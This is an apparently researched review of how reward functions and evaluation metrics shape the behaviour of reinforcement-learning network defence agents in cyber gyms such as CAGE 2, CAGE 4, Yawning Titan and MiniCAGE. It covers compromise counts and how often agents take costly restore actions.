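# Measuring risk-taking and costly actions in learned cyber defence agents

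## How network defence agents are trained and what their rewards count

An autonomous cyber defence (ACD) agent is software that chooses and carries out defensive actions on a computer network without a person approving each one. It might scan a machine for intruders, wipe the machine and restore it to a clean state, or set up a decoy service to catch attackers. Security teams already automate some of this work with playbooks, which are fixed rules for isolating or restoring a machine when a known attack signature appears. ACD researchers want to replace these with a policy, a learned rule for choosing the agent's next action based on what it observes. They mainly use reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to increase a numerical score.

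Learned defenders remain a research subject. In *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures*, an audit of one of the field's main benchmarks, Rice, Park and Kwasinski (2026) wrote that, as of November 2026, they knew of no defender in production whose response policy came from reinforcement learning. Nearly all the evidence for such defenders comes from simulators and a few small testbeds. This evidence therefore depends heavily on what the simulators count as good defence, particularly how they treat costly actions. These are actions that disrupt legitimate use whether or not an attacker is present, such as restoring or isolating a machine.

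### The training loop

These simulators run in discrete steps. At each step the agent chooses an action, and the environment returns a new observation and a reward, which is a single number. *Building Better Environments for Autonomous Cyber Defence* (Hicks, Bates and colleagues, 2026), which draws on a workshop with 25 specialists, describes the usual roles. The defender is the blue agent and the attacker is the red agent. Some simulators add green agents, which represent ordinary users. Everything other than the defender, including the attacker and users, is part of the defender's environment.

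The blue agent sees only part of what is going on. A typical observation is a short list of bits for each machine, for instance one bit showing whether a detector has flagged a compromise, and the detector can miss things. From such observations the agent has to learn which actions lead to high rewards over time. Formally, it learns to maximise the expected value of

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

where r₁, r₂ and so on are the rewards of the coming steps and γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards weigh. Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis (2026), in *Beyond Rewards in RL for Cyber Defence*, used γ = 0.99. At that value a penalty 100 steps away weighs a little over a third as much as an immediate one.

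The agent learns what counts as good or bad defence only from its rewards. If restoring a healthy machine carries no penalty, the agent has no direct reason to avoid it, even though users dislike losing their machines.

Agents train in a simulator, or cyber gym, because they learn by trial and error. An untrained agent acts more or less at random, and on a working network it would wipe machines that people were using and ignore real intrusions. Training also requires far more attacks than any real network could safely undergo. Bates and colleagues trained each of their agents for between half a million and 2.5 million steps. However, an agent may learn quirks of the simulator. Hicks and colleagues warn that such an agent can score very well in the gym and then behave poorly and unpredictably on a real network.

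A gym divides time into episodes, each a simulated attack and defence of fixed length. A training run trains one agent from a random start, and repeated runs can yield quite different policies. Bates and colleagues therefore trained 25 agents for each condition and tested every finished policy over 1,000 episodes. They trained most of their agents with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used algorithm in ACD research that adjusts the policy in small steps. They repeated the work with deep Q-learning (DQN), which instead estimates the long-run value of each action.

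### Three gyms

Yawning Titan is the simplest of the relevant gyms. *Developing Optimal Causal Cyber-Defence Agents via Cyber Security Simulation* (2022) introduced it as an abstract, highly configurable simulator for training defenders on networks of any layout. Bates and colleagues used it to simulate a line of 2, 5, 10, 20 or 50 nodes, where the attacker enters at a fixed point and tries to take as many nodes as possible. The attacker attacks on 90% of its turns and does nothing on the rest, and its attacks always succeed. The defender can scan the network or restore a node, and in an extended version it can also place a decoy. Episodes last 100 steps. The network is simpler than any a real organisation would run, which let the researchers work out the best achievable score by hand for some conditions and check whether agents reached it.

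CAGE 2, the second in a series of public competitions (CAGE stands for Cyber Autonomy Gym for Experimentation), is structured more like an office network. *On Autonomous Agents in a Cyber Defence Environment* (Kiely, Bowman and colleagues, 2023), written by the competition's organisers, describes it. The network supports a factory and has 13 hosts in three subnets. The user subnet has five machines, the enterprise subnet has three servers and the defender's own host, and the operational subnet has three hosts and the operational server, which is the attacker's target. The attacker, called the red agent, starts each episode with full control of one user machine, from which the defender can never evict it, and works towards the operational server. It discovers hosts and then their services, exploits a weakness, and escalates its privileges to root (full administrative control). At the operational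 server it takes an action called Impact, which disrupts the factory's operations.

The blue agent picks one of 145 actions at each step. Sleep and Monitor need no target, and the other 143 come from applying eleven kinds of action to any of the 13 hosts: Analyse, Remove, Restore and eight types of decoy. The difference between Remove and Restore explains much of what defenders do in this gym. Remove works only if the attacker has exploited a machine but not yet gained root access, while Restore works even after that. Escalation to root always succeeds once attempted, so a defender that misses the short gap between exploit and escalation has to use Restore, which carries a reward penalty.

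CAGE 2 supplies scripted attackers. B-line starts with knowledge of the network and takes the shortest route to the operational server, while Meander explores each subnet thoroughly before moving on. A third, Sleep, does nothing, which tests whether a defender can recognise that there is no threat. Competition episodes lasted 30, 50 or 100 steps.

The original software is slow and has faults, some of which affect the reward. In *CybORG++*, Emerson, Bates and colleagues (2024) found that only certain kinds of exploit reliably triggered the penalty for a compromised host, and that the defender's observations sometimes missed an exploit. They released a corrected version along with MiniCAGE, a lightweight rebuild that ran about 950 times as fast with 100 copies in parallel. To check the rebuild, they ran six pairings of scripted defenders and attackers in both environments for 500 episodes each,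 and the rewards matched almost perfectly. However, MiniCAGE merges the decoys into one action per host, so the figure of 145 actions applies to CAGE 2 but not to MiniCAGE.

CAGE 4 is much larger. Its official description, *CAGE Challenge 4*, was published by TTCP, a defence research partnership of five English-speaking countries. Five blue agents defend a military base and its headquarters. The network layout changes between episodes, with one to six servers and three to ten user machines in each security zone. Every machine has a green user, who sometimes sets off a false alarm and occasionally lets an attacker in by opening a phishing email. Each episode lasts 500 steps, and the zones that matter most change with the phase of the mission.

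Actions in CAGE 4 also take time. A Restore occupies its agent for five steps, a Remove for three, and an Analyse or a decoy for two, and the agent cannot cancel an action once it has started. A needless Restore therefore ties up both the agent and the machine.

### Dense rewards and their price lists

A dense reward adds up many penalties and bonuses at every step. The CAGE 2 reward is the best-known example in the field, and it fits on one line:

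reward per step = −0.1 × (user hosts held) − 1 × (servers held) − 1 (if blue restores) − 10 (if red carries out Impact)

A machine counts as "held" when the attacker has root access to it, except for the attacker's permanent foothold, which is not counted. If the red agent has root on two further user machines and one enterprise server while the blue agent uses Restore, the penalty for that step is 0.2 + 1 + 1 = 2.2 points. The best possible total is zero, which requires that the attacker never gains root on another machine and that the defender never uses Restore. There is no penalty for a machine that the attacker has exploited but not yet gained root on.

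Penalties of this kind also set the relative weight of defensive actions and compromised machines. One Restore carries the same penalty as leaving a user machine in the attacker's hands for ten steps, or an enterprise server for one. Taken on its own, restoring a compromised user machine therefore improves the total reward only if the attacker would otherwise have kept it for more than ten steps. A defender that looks ahead should also consider where the attacker will go next from that machine, but it has to learn this from experience because the penalties don't specify it.

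Bates and colleagues criticise several of these penalty rates. The penalty for a compromised operational server is 1, the same as for an enterprise server, although an attacker there is one action away from an Impact. The penalty for each of the three other operational hosts is only 0.1, the same as for a user machine, although these hosts are also close to the target. Neither choice matters much against the B-line attacker, which follows one known route, but the low penalty for the operational hosts would be a problem if an attacker came through them.

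Yawning Titan penalises the defender 1 point for restoring a node, 10 for isolating one and 8 for adding a deceptive node, and rewards it half a point for doing nothing. Each compromised node adds a penalty of 1 point per step, but only once the attacker holds more than 30% of the network. The penalty for isolating a node, which is a precaution, is as large as the one CAGE 2 gives for the attacker's worst success. Bates and colleagues call the values arbitrary and found no clear justification for their size. That criticism seems fair, because although a single reward number has to weigh a lost workstation against a wiped one, neither gym bases that weighting on a measured cost of downtime or of a breach.

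Designers accept these difficulties because dense rewards help with learning. An agent whose reward reflects every compromised machine at every step gets feedback long before it can defend the whole network. But the extra terms can change which policy is best. Bates and colleagues cite a known result that added rewards are guaranteed to leave the best policy unchanged only if they equal the difference in some fixed "potential" between one state and the next. A flat penalty for restoring a machine does not have that form. A designer may want the penalty to change the policy, since restoring causes real disruption, but then the penalty has to be about the right size.

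### Sparse rewards

A sparse reward gives a signal in only a few states, such as when no machine is compromised, and does not penalise individual actions. Bates and colleagues compared three sparse rewards with two dense ones.

| Design | Yawning Titan, each step | CAGE 2, each step |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse positive (SP) | +1 with no compromised node | +1 with no compromised node and the attacker in the user subnet |
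| Sparse negative (SN) | −1 with every node compromised | −1 for an Impact on the operational server |
| Sparse positive-negative (SPN) | Both of the above | Both of the above |
| Dense negative (DN) | −1 per compromised node | Not run |
| Complex dense negative (CDN) | −1 per compromised node, −0.5 for a restore, −0.25 for a decoy, −0.1 for doing nothing | The standard CAGE 2 price list |

A reward is "sparse" when few states carry it, even if the agent receives it often. An SP agent that keeps a Yawning Titan network clean collects a point at every step. SP can work because each episode begins with the network clean or nearly so, which means even a novice agent receives the reward early and learns what loses it. With SN, the disaster that triggers the penalty becomes rarer as the defender improves, leaving the agent less to learn from. Bates and colleagues limit their case for sparse rewards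 because the agent may not start near the goal in other safety-critical tasks.

The CDN label covers two reward schemes that penalise restores differently. In the Yawning Titan version, the penalty for a restore equals half the penalty for one node being compromised for one step. In CAGE 2, it equals the penalty for a user machine being compromised for ten steps, which makes it twenty times larger in relative terms. The Yawning Titan version also differs from that gym's own reward list: it halves the restore penalty and replaces the bonus for inaction with a small penalty. A shared restore penalty therefore can't explain similar behaviour by CDN agents in the two gyms, and the different penalties are only one of several possible causes when their behaviour differs.

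### Price, disruption and harm

Average reward mixes three separate things: the penalty a designer chose for an action, the disruption the action causes to the machine's users, and the attacker's harm, which consists of the machines it controls and the operations it stops. In CAGE 2, average reward does not measure disruption directly. *Reward Shaping for Happier Autonomous Cyber Security Agents* (2023) explains the one-point penalty for Restore as standing for the disruption to benign users, and *An Attentive Graph Agent for Topology-Adaptive Cyber Defence* (2025) gives the same reading. But the penalty is the same for an idle workstation as for the server on which the factory depends.

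Changing the reward function changes the penalty the agent receives for an action, but not the disruption the action causes. SP, SN, SPN and DN don't penalise the agent for restoring a machine, yet the machine's user loses just as much work as under CDN, which does.

An average score that combines restore costs and intrusion penalties also doesn't show how much each contributed, which an operator would want to know. One of the stronger CAGE 2 entries lost an average of between 11.0 and 11.8 points per 100-step episode against B-line, by Kiely and colleagues' 95% confidence interval. A defender could lose that much by making eleven restores with almost no intrusion, or by making no restores while an attacker stayed on an enterprise server for eleven steps.

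Simulated users make it possible to observe disruption instead of assuming a penalty for it. Hicks and colleagues caution that without them, a blue agent may learn to defend well while badly disrupting normal traffic. CAGE 4 has such users, and according to CAGE Challenge's *2 Agents*, most of its reward comes from how blue's action or inaction affects them. The gym also applies a fixed penalty of one point for each Restore. The total is still a single number, which can fall by the same amount whether the defender or the attacker locks a user out.

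## Damage that the reward does not record

An average reward does not always show who caused a loss, and it can leave out some losses. Many cyber gyms calculate the reward from the state of the network at the end of each time step. If an attacker takes over a machine and the defender restores it before the step ends, the reward contains no penalty for the intrusion.

### Compromises that begin and end within one step

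This gap comes from how simulators handle time. On a real network, attackers, users and defenders all act at once. A simulator moves in discrete steps, so its designers have to choose whose action takes effect first. *Developing Optimal Causal Cyber-Defence Agents via Cyber Security Simulation* describes the order in Yawning Titan, where the attacker acts, then the defender acts, and then the environment returns a reward. Bates and colleagues describe the same order as standard in CAGE 2. *CyGym* (2025), a simulator for studying network defence as a game, lets both sides choose their actions at the same time but applies the attacker's before the defender's.

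The agent can't see the brief compromise either, because its observation also describes the end of the step. In Bates and colleagues' version of Yawning Titan, the observation includes the compromise status of every node. Hicks and colleagues report that workshop participants called this kind of information "magic" because it comes straight from the simulator's state and real monitoring tools could not reliably supply it. Even with this information, the agent can't reliably tell a step in which it cleaned up an intrusion from one in which nothing happened.

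In this version of Yawning Titan, a brief compromise does little lasting harm. The attacker can spread only from a node it already holds, so restoring that node promptly stops the spread. On a real machine, the attacker might copy passwords or files before the restore, and wiping the machine would not undo the theft. *NetForge RL* (Jankowski, 2026) describes a simulator that models part of this problem. Its attacker can steal an access token from one machine and use it to enter the most secure zone of the network, until the defender takes the costly action of changing keys across the whole network.

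How much damage goes unrecorded in this way depends on how long defensive actions take. In CAGE 4, a Restore takes five steps, so one ordered in response to an intrusion cannot finish in the same step as the intrusion, and the compromise should still be present when that step ends. Jankowski's simulator also gives attacks a duration. In one example, an exploit begins at time 0 and needs five time units. The defender orders an isolation at time 2, which takes effect at time 3 and cancels the exploit before it can compromise anything. In Yawning Titan, the defender would have cleaned up a compromise that had already happened, and the reward would not show the difference.

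### The ground truth score

Bates and colleagues' remedy is to count compromised machines twice in each step, once part-way through and once at the end, and to keep the larger number. They call this the ground truth score:

score(t) = max(compromised during step t, compromised at the end of step t)

In one example, the attacker holds three nodes partway through a step and two at its end. The score for that step is max(3, 2) = 3, whereas a reward based on the final state reflects only two. An agent's overall score is the average over all steps, and lower is better. Because the score does not use the training reward, researchers can use it to compare agents that learned from different rewards.

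The clearest case comes from Yawning Titan when the attacker moves first. A well-trained sparse positive (SP) agent, which earns a point for each step that ends with no compromised node, responds by restoring a node at every step. In the 90% of steps when the attacker attacks, it holds one node part-way through the step and none at the end, for a score of max(1, 0) = 1. When it does nothing, the score is 0. The average is therefore

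0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9 compromised nodes per step.

The attacker gets in about 90 times in a 100-step episode, but the agent still earns all 100 points available because it cleans up every intrusion before the step ends. Someone who saw only the reward would wrongly conclude that the attacker never got in. The agent has not done badly, since no defender can score below 0.9 when each attack lands before it can respond.

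If the defender moves first and has no decoys, the same policy still scores 0.9. But the attacker now moves last, so after a successful attack the node is compromised when the environment calculates the reward. The agent earns its point only when the attacker does nothing, which lowers its total to about 10. The two sides alternate turns in both cases, and only the boundary between steps differs. The reward is a poor measure of damage because moving that boundary reduces it from 100 to about 10.

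### Rewards on different scales

Even without hidden compromises, average rewards could not show which of two differently trained agents defends better, because their reward scales differ. An SP agent scores between 0 and 100 points per episode, while a sparse negative (SN) agent scores between −100 and 0, so zero is the worst possible result for SP and the best for SN. A dense negative (DN) agent loses a point for every compromised node at every step and can fall to −5,000 on a 50-node network.

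Bates and colleagues list average rewards beside ground truth scores. These are the figures for PPO agents in Yawning Titan when the attacker moves first and the defender can scan, restore or place decoys, averaged over all five network sizes:

| Training reward | Top of its scale, per episode | Average reward, per episode | Compromised nodes per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| SP | 100 | 100.0 | 0.9 |
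| SPN | 100 | 80.0 | 0.9 |
| DN | 0 | −492.9 | 4.1 |
| CDN | 0 | −657.8 | 5.7 |
| SN | 0 | 0.0 | 9.3 |

SN agents get the best reward possible on their scale but the worst score in the table. Their reward falls only when the attacker holds every node, so they can avoid any penalty by keeping one node clean. On the five-node network, they let the attacker hold 3.9 nodes on average, close to the maximum of four that carries no penalty. SP and sparse positive-negative (SPN) agents have the same score, but their rewards differ by 20 points.

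These rewards are less reliable than the scores beside them. A DN total of −492.9 over 100 steps means the attacker held an average of 4.9 nodes at the end of each step. The ground truth score can never be lower than this end-of-step count, yet it is 4.1. The two averages therefore can't come from the same episodes, possibly because the rewards were recorded during training, when agents still try random actions. The table is therefore weak evidence of how closely reward and score track each other in general. The SP case doesn't depend on the table, because it can be worked out by hand from the rules of the gym.

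Jankowski warns of a similar problem with comparing scenarios within one simulator, NetForge RL. In its ransomware scenario, the defender earns 5 points for isolating a compromised machine and loses 2 for isolating a clean one. In the industrial scenarios, it loses 10,000 points if the attacker physically destroys a controller. Jankowski also supplies a version of the reward squeezed into the range from −1 to 1 for comparisons across scenarios, but the squeezed rewards still measure different things.

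Another option is to judge all agents by one existing reward, whatever they trained on, as Bates and colleagues did in MiniCAGE with the standard CAGE 2 reward. Agents trained on that reward came first, with an average of −0.99 per step, followed by SPN at −1.01, SP at −1.37 and SN at −2.25. By ground truth score, SP agents came first and the CAGE-trained agents third. SPN and SP also had better medians, at −0.96 and −0.97, than the CAGE-trained agents, at −1.09. A shared reward puts all agents on the same scale, but it also applies its own penalties to all of them, which gives an advantage to agents that trained on those penalties.

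### Comparing five rewards by the damage they allow

The score first appeared in a smaller study, *Less is more?* (Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis, 2025), which compared SP, SN and a dense reward in Yawning Titan only, using PPO and two fixed orders of moves. There the score was a penalty, so the best possible result with the attacker moving first was −0.9 instead of 0.9. SP agents achieved that result on every network from 2 to 50 nodes. Agents trained with the dense reward achieved it only on the two-node network, and their score fell to −7.68 on the largest when they could only scan or restore.

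In that study, SP did worse than the dense reward on the 50-node network when the defender moved first and had no decoys. The attacker held an average of 12.68 nodes against SP agents and 8.30 against dense-reward agents. Bates and colleagues explained that, in this setting, a clean network at the end of a step depended on the attacker doing nothing, which happened only one time in ten. The agent therefore rarely received its reward and learned little from it. With decoys, an agent could stop the attacker in advance, and SP again did better than the dense reward.

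The 2026 version, presented at the machine learning conference ICML, is much larger. It covers the five rewards, both gyms and both learning algorithms, and adds a random order of moves. The Yawning Titan experiments use five network sizes, three orders of moves and two sets of defensive actions. With five rewards and 25 training runs for each combination, they produce 3,750 PPO agents, not counting DQN, MiniCAGE or the additional tests. Bates and colleagues estimate that the whole project took about 1,478 processor days. They used close to the default settings of a standard software library and did not search for better ones, so careful tuning might improve the results for any of the rewards.

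The table gives the average number of compromised machines per step, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets. The Yawning Titan results are averaged over network sizes and orders of moves, and are for agents that could place decoys.

| Training reward | Yawning Titan, PPO | Yawning Titan, DQN | MiniCAGE, PPO | MiniCAGE, DQN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPN | 2.00 (1.38–2.63) | 1.12 (0.56–1.69) | 1.35 (1.23–1.48) | 1.51 (1.45–1.58) |
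| SP | 2.69 (2.02–3.36) | 1.48 (1.03–1.93) | 1.29 (1.24–1.34) | 1.48 (1.42–1.55) |
| CDN | 6.21 (5.10–7.32) | 5.44 (4.27–6.62) | 1.41 (1.31–1.51) | 1.57 (1.52–1.63) |
| DN | 6.29 (5.14–7.44) | 3.80 (2.81–4.78) | Not run | Not run |
| SN | 10.29 (9.10–11.47) | 5.98 (3.11–8.86) | 2.77 (2.66–2.87) | 2.75 (2.67–2.84) |

In Yawning Titan, agents trained on SP or SPN let the attacker hold less than half as many nodes as agents trained on either dense reward. The confidence intervals for these two groups are far apart under both algorithms. Those for SP and SPN overlap, so neither is clearly better than the other. SN, whose penalty becomes rarer as the agent improves, does worst with PPO, so a sparse reward is not enough by itself to limit the attacker.

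The averages mostly reflect the largest network, because the score is the number of nodes, not the proportion. With PPO, SP agents scored between 0.60 and 0.63 on networks of 2, 5 and 10 nodes, 1.87 on 20 nodes and 9.75 on 50. DN agents scored 0.98 on 2 nodes and 17.78 on 50. The two differ by less than one node on the 2- and 5-node networks and by about 2.6 nodes on the 10-node network, and most of SP's advantage in the overall average comes from the 20- and 50-node networks.

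The breakdown by network size gives CDN agents an average of 8.73 compromised nodes on a five-node network, which must be wrong. The CDN figures in that breakdown average 7.63, but the table of overall results lists 6.21. Bates and colleagues also rank DN ahead of CDN in their text, although the overall averages put CDN ahead. The order of these two dense rewards under PPO is therefore uncertain, but SP and SPN did better than both whichever CDN average is used.

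The gap between SP and CDN is much smaller in MiniCAGE. With PPO it is 0.12 machines, or about one extra compromised machine every eight steps. The PPO confidence intervals overlap slightly, between 1.31 and 1.34, and the DQN intervals also overlap, so the data suggest a small advantage for SP but don't firmly establish it. In a summary for general readers, Bates and colleagues say that the advantage of sparse rewards grows with the size and realism of the environment. The Yawning Titan results support the claim about size. If anything, the evidence on realism contradicts the claim, since the advantage nearly disappears in MiniCAGE, which looks more like an office network. But the two gyms also differ in many other ways, including the number of machines and the actions available.

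### Sparsity or a positive sign?

The sign of the reward does not explain the advantage of SP and SPN. They are the only two of the five rewards that give points for a clean network, while DN and SN give only penalties and CDN gives almost only penalties, so Bates and colleagues tested whether the advantage came from positive numbers rather than sparsity. They subtracted one point per step from SP, so that the agent received 0 for a clean network and −1 otherwise, and made DN positive by giving a point for each clean node. On a ten-node network with the attacker moving first, all 25 runs with the negative SP still reached the best possible score of 0.90. The positive DN scored 1.49 without decoys and 1.64 with them, close to the original DN's 1.57 and 1.82.

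A further test with other constants showed that such shifts can still disturb learning. The standard PPO software caps the combined size of two updates, one to the policy and one to the agent's forecast of future reward. Shifting the reward made the forecast errors large, so the forecast's update took up most of the cap and the policy learned more slowly. Most of the effect disappeared after Bates and colleagues gave each update its own cap and adjusted other settings.

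The same mechanism might make dense rewards perform worse, since their totals are far larger on big networks. Neither test included a rescaled dense reward to check this. The mechanism is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because dense rewards also did worse with DQN, which has no separate policy to slow down.

### Limits of a plain count

Calculating the score involves counting compromised machines twice per time step, which requires knowing exactly which machines the attacker holds at every moment. No real defender knows this. Mandiant, a security company that investigates breaches, found that attackers in its 2025 cases spent a median of 14 days in a network before anyone detected them. The organisation first found the evidence itself in only 52% of cases. An outside party told it in 34%, and the attackers told it in the remaining 14%.

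Even simulators don't always provide the necessary record. Rice and colleagues had to build their own recorder for CAGE 4 because the competition's evaluation script does not save the true state of the network. They also found that judging the same restores by the true state, rather than by the evidence available to the defender, changes how many count as correct.

Bates and colleagues acknowledge that the score relies on privileged information. They present it as a tool for evaluating agents and designing rewards during training, not as a signal for agents in operation. This is reasonable, since a researcher who controls the simulator has no reason to ignore what it records. But operators cannot confirm a good score after deployment, when they would most want to check it.

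The score also has weaknesses within the simulator. It adds one for each compromised machine, whether a spare workstation or the server that runs a factory. Two agents with equal scores can therefore leave the attacker in very different positions. The standard CAGE 2 reward is at least designed to distinguish these cases, even if its penalties are arbitrary.

The score also does not record how long each compromise lasts. An average of 0.9 compromised nodes per step over 100 steps could mean 90 separate intrusions that the defender ended after one step each, or one machine that the attacker held for 90 steps in a row. In the second case, the attacker has far more time to search files and prepare its next move. Dwell time, the figure in Mandiant's report, measures this duration. In NetForge RL, Jankowski reports a comparable measure, the mean time to containment, separately from the number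 of compromised machines. A step in Yawning Titan also does not correspond to a fixed period on a real network. Hicks and colleagues point out that real defensive actions can take seconds, minutes or longer, so 0.9 nodes per step cannot be converted directly into hours of exposure.

Finally, the score does not measure the disruption that the defender causes. Yawning Titan's designers penalised defensive actions to rule out trivial solutions, such as disconnecting every node. That solution could score very well if only compromises were counted. The SP agent in the worked example gets the best possible score by restoring a node at every step, including steps in which the attacker does nothing. Jankowski's simulator reports service uptime and the number of isolated machines alongside compromises, so that researchers can spot a defender that keeps attackers out by making the network useless.

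This omission also affects how fair the comparison between rewards is. A CDN agent can earn more reward by leaving a machine compromised for a while to avoid the restore penalty, but this worsens its score. SP and SPN agents face no such trade-off. The DN results suggest that this trade-off is not the main reason for the gap in Yawning Titan. DN has no restore penalty and penalises every compromised node, which makes it the closest of the five rewards to the score, yet its agents still let the attacker hold more than twice as many nodes as SP agents did. MiniCAGE has no DN result for the same check, and the gap between SP and CDN there is small enough that the restore penalty could account for it.

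## How often, and on which machines, agents take costly actions

A defender that restores a machine at every step can earn full reward and the best possible ground truth score while constantly interrupting people's work. Counting its costly actions reveals this behaviour. The count doesn't depend on the reward function or on knowing where the attacker is, so researchers can apply it to any agent, and an operator could keep the same count on a real network.

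### From a raw count to a weighted one

The simplest measure is the raw count, the number of times an agent takes an action during an episode. Dividing this count by the number of steps gives the rate per step, which can be compared across episodes of different lengths. Fifty restores mean one every two steps in a 100-step CAGE 2 episode, but one every ten steps in a 500-step CAGE 4 episode.

A count by type of machine separates, for example, restores of office workstations from restores of servers. A cost-weighted count multiplies the number for each type by a weight and adds up the results:

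weighted count = w₁n₁ + w₂n₂ + w₃n₃ + …

Here n₁ is the number of restores on one type of machine and w₁ is the cost of one such restore.

Someone who knows what the machines are for should set the weights. In *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents* (2026), an outside party that had also designed the network's functions gave each host an availability value from 1 to 5. The defender loses the host's full value for every step an application is shut down, and half that value for every step the host's connections are restricted. Before discounting, ten steps of shutdown on a host rated 4 therefore lose the defender 40 points, and ten steps of restriction lose it 20.

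That scheme also accounts for duration, which a plain count ignores. Duration matters less in CAGE 2, where a restore disrupts service for one time step, according to *Alignment of Autonomous Cyber Defense Agents via Adaptive Policy Shaping* (2026). Eighty restores there therefore cause 80 steps of lost service, spread over one or more machines.

### Restores in MiniCAGE

Bates and colleagues counted the actions their MiniCAGE agents took over 1,000 episodes of 100 steps each. The table gives the average number of restores per episode.

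| Training reward | User hosts | Enterprise hosts | Operational server | All restores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CDN | 16.31 | 57.36 | 11.91 | 85.58 |
| SPN | 62.86 | 5.18 | 7.15 | 75.18 |
| SP | 62.93 | 3.01 | 0.38 | 66.33 |
| SN | 6.67 | 4.76 | 17.17 | 28.60 |

The paper does not give the number of trained policies over which these counts were averaged. If the figures describe one policy per reward, another training run might change them considerably. The difference of nine restores between SP and SPN is therefore weak evidence that the two rewards have different effects.

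Agents differ much more in where they restore. SP agents make 95% of their restores on user hosts, while CDN agents, trained on the standard CAGE 2 reward, make two thirds of theirs on enterprise hosts. If 57 restores were spread evenly over that subnet's three servers, they would interrupt each server about once every five steps. SN agents make 60% of their few restores on the operational server, the only machine their reward gives them a direct reason to protect.

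The agents also differ in how often they use Remove, the milder action that works only before the attacker gains root access. SP agents use it 15.39 times per episode and CDN agents 3.34 times. This is surprising because the CDN agents are trained on the CAGE 2 reward, which subtracts a point for each Restore and nothing for a Remove, yet they use Remove least.

### An example with weights

Suppose that restoring a user host costs 1 unit, an enterprise host 3 and the operational server 10. These weights are invented, but they reflect the usual view that more people depend on a server than on a workstation. For SP agents, the weighted count is

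62.93 × 1 + 3.01 × 3 + 0.38 × 10 ≈ 76.

The same calculation for the other agents changes the order:

| Training reward | Raw count | Weighted count |
|---|---|---|
| SP | 66 | 76 |
| SPN | 75 | 150 |
| SN | 29 | 193 |
| CDN | 86 | 307 |

SN agents are the least disruptive by raw count but third least by weighted count, because each of their 17 restores of the operational server counts ten times. SP agents are the least disruptive by weighted count. Their weighted count is barely higher than their raw count because they rarely restore a server.

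This order depends partly on the weights. With the enterprise weight kept at 3, SN agents remain the least disruptive as long as restoring the operational server is weighted no more than about three times as heavily as restoring a user host. CDN agents remain the most disruptive until that ratio reaches about 32, when SN agents overtake them. An operator with only rough weights could therefore still conclude that CDN agents disrupt this network most, but would need a better estimate to choose between SP and SN agents on disruption alone.

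Some designers include such weights in the training reward. In *Learning to Communicate in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Cyber Defence* (2025), the penalty for a restore depends on the importance of the host. The agent also loses half a point for each unnecessary Remove or Analyse and a full point for each block on network traffic. This discourages the agent from disrupting important machines, but researchers would still need to report the counts separately.

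### Do sparse rewards make agents sparing?

Bates and colleagues say that agents trained with sparse rewards can "make sparing use of costly defensive actions" even when the rewards include no penalty for those actions. In MiniCAGE, SP and SPN agents restore less often than CDN agents, and they mostly restore machines that matter less. But "sparing" overstates the restraint of an agent that restores a machine in two steps out of three. On an office network, SP's 63 restores of user hosts would mean repeatedly wiping a handful of workstations.

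The Yawning Titan results are more mixed. The counts are averages over 25 agents per condition and all network sizes, for agents that could place decoys.

| Training reward | Restores, attacker first | Restores, defender first | Restores, random order |
|---|---|---|---|
| SP | 100 | 0.63 | 59.07 |
| SPN | 100 | 32.71 | 73.52 |
| DN | 88.40 | 59.84 | 89.40 |
| CDN | 81.29 | 41.07 | 80.71 |
| SN | 67.61 | 42.96 | 82.43 |

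The claim fails when the attacker moves first. In that case, SP and SPN agents restore a node in all 100 steps, more than any of the other agents. They never scan the network instead, although scanning disrupts nobody. Their reward does not penalise restoring, and scanning does not clean the node, so they have no incentive to restore less often.

When the defender moves first, the claim holds for SP, whose agents restore less than once per episode. They place decoys in almost all the other steps and stop attacks before they succeed. SP agents also restore least when the order is random. SPN agents restore less often than CDN agents in both conditions, but the difference is fairly small. Averaged over the three orders of moves, SP agents restore about 53 times per episode, CDN agents 68 and SPN agents 69. The evidence for restraint is therefore much stronger for SP than for SPN.

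Whether 99 decoys count as restraint depends on how disruptive a decoy is. In their CDN reward, Bates and colleagues penalise a decoy half as much as a restore because they reason that it disturbs one service for a short time. At that rate, SP agents' actions in the defender-first condition are equivalent to about 50 restores, against 70 for CDN agents. SP agents still do better, but by much less than a comparison of 0.63 with 41.07 suggests.

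A low count is not good in itself either. CDN agents make 19 fewer restores than SP agents when the attacker moves first, but they let the attacker hold far more nodes. In MiniCAGE, SN agents restore least and defend worst. An agent that never acted would have the lowest possible count. Counts are therefore useful only alongside a measure of damage, and they don't show whether each restore was justified.

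### Why CDN agents restore servers

Bates and colleagues explain the CDN pattern by the relative size of the penalties. One restore carries the same penalty as leaving a user host compromised for ten steps or an enterprise server compromised for one, so the immediate penalties favour restoring the server and leaving the user host alone. But the attacker has to pass through a user host to reach the servers, so leaving a user host compromised keeps the attacker close to the target. Bates and colleagues suggest that these conflicting signals bias the agent towards restoring servers.

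This fits the distribution of restores well. It may also help explain the high total, since an attacker who keeps a foothold on the user hosts can return to the same server each time the agent restores it. No experiment in MiniCAGE varied only the restore penalty, so this explanation is still a hypothesis.

The closest test of whether penalising actions changes behaviour is in Yawning Titan, where DN and CDN give the same penalty for compromised nodes but only CDN penalises actions. CDN agents make between 7 and 19 fewer restores per episode than DN agents, depending on the order of moves, and mostly place decoys instead. Penalties therefore seem to influence which actions agents choose. However, the reduction in restores is modest, and in MiniCAGE the only agents penalised for restores make the most restores.

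Incomplete training is another likely reason for the high total. One of the stronger CAGE 2 competition entries lost fewer than 12 points per 100-step episode against the same attacker. Each restore loses a point, so that entry averaged at most about 12 restores per episode. Bates and colleagues' CDN agents lost an average of 99 points per episode on the same scale. If that average and the action counts come from the same policies, restores account for about 86 of those points.

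The comparison is inexact because the competition ran on the original software, whose faults affected some penalties. But the gap is far too large for the reward to require 86 restores, and a well-trained agent has a strong incentive under that reward to restore rarely. Bates and colleagues' results show that SP and SPN lead to fewer restores than CDN under near-default training settings, but not that a dense reward leads to heavy restoring when designers tune the training carefully.

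### How restores affect CAGE 4 scores

In CAGE 4, the number of restores accounts for much of the difference between two defenders, KEEP and H-MARL Expert. KEEP uses a graph neural network, and H-MARL Expert splits decisions between a high-level and a low-level policy. They are the two trained defenders with public code and weights, and researchers often compare new agents with them. Rice and colleagues ran both for 100 episodes and recorded every action.

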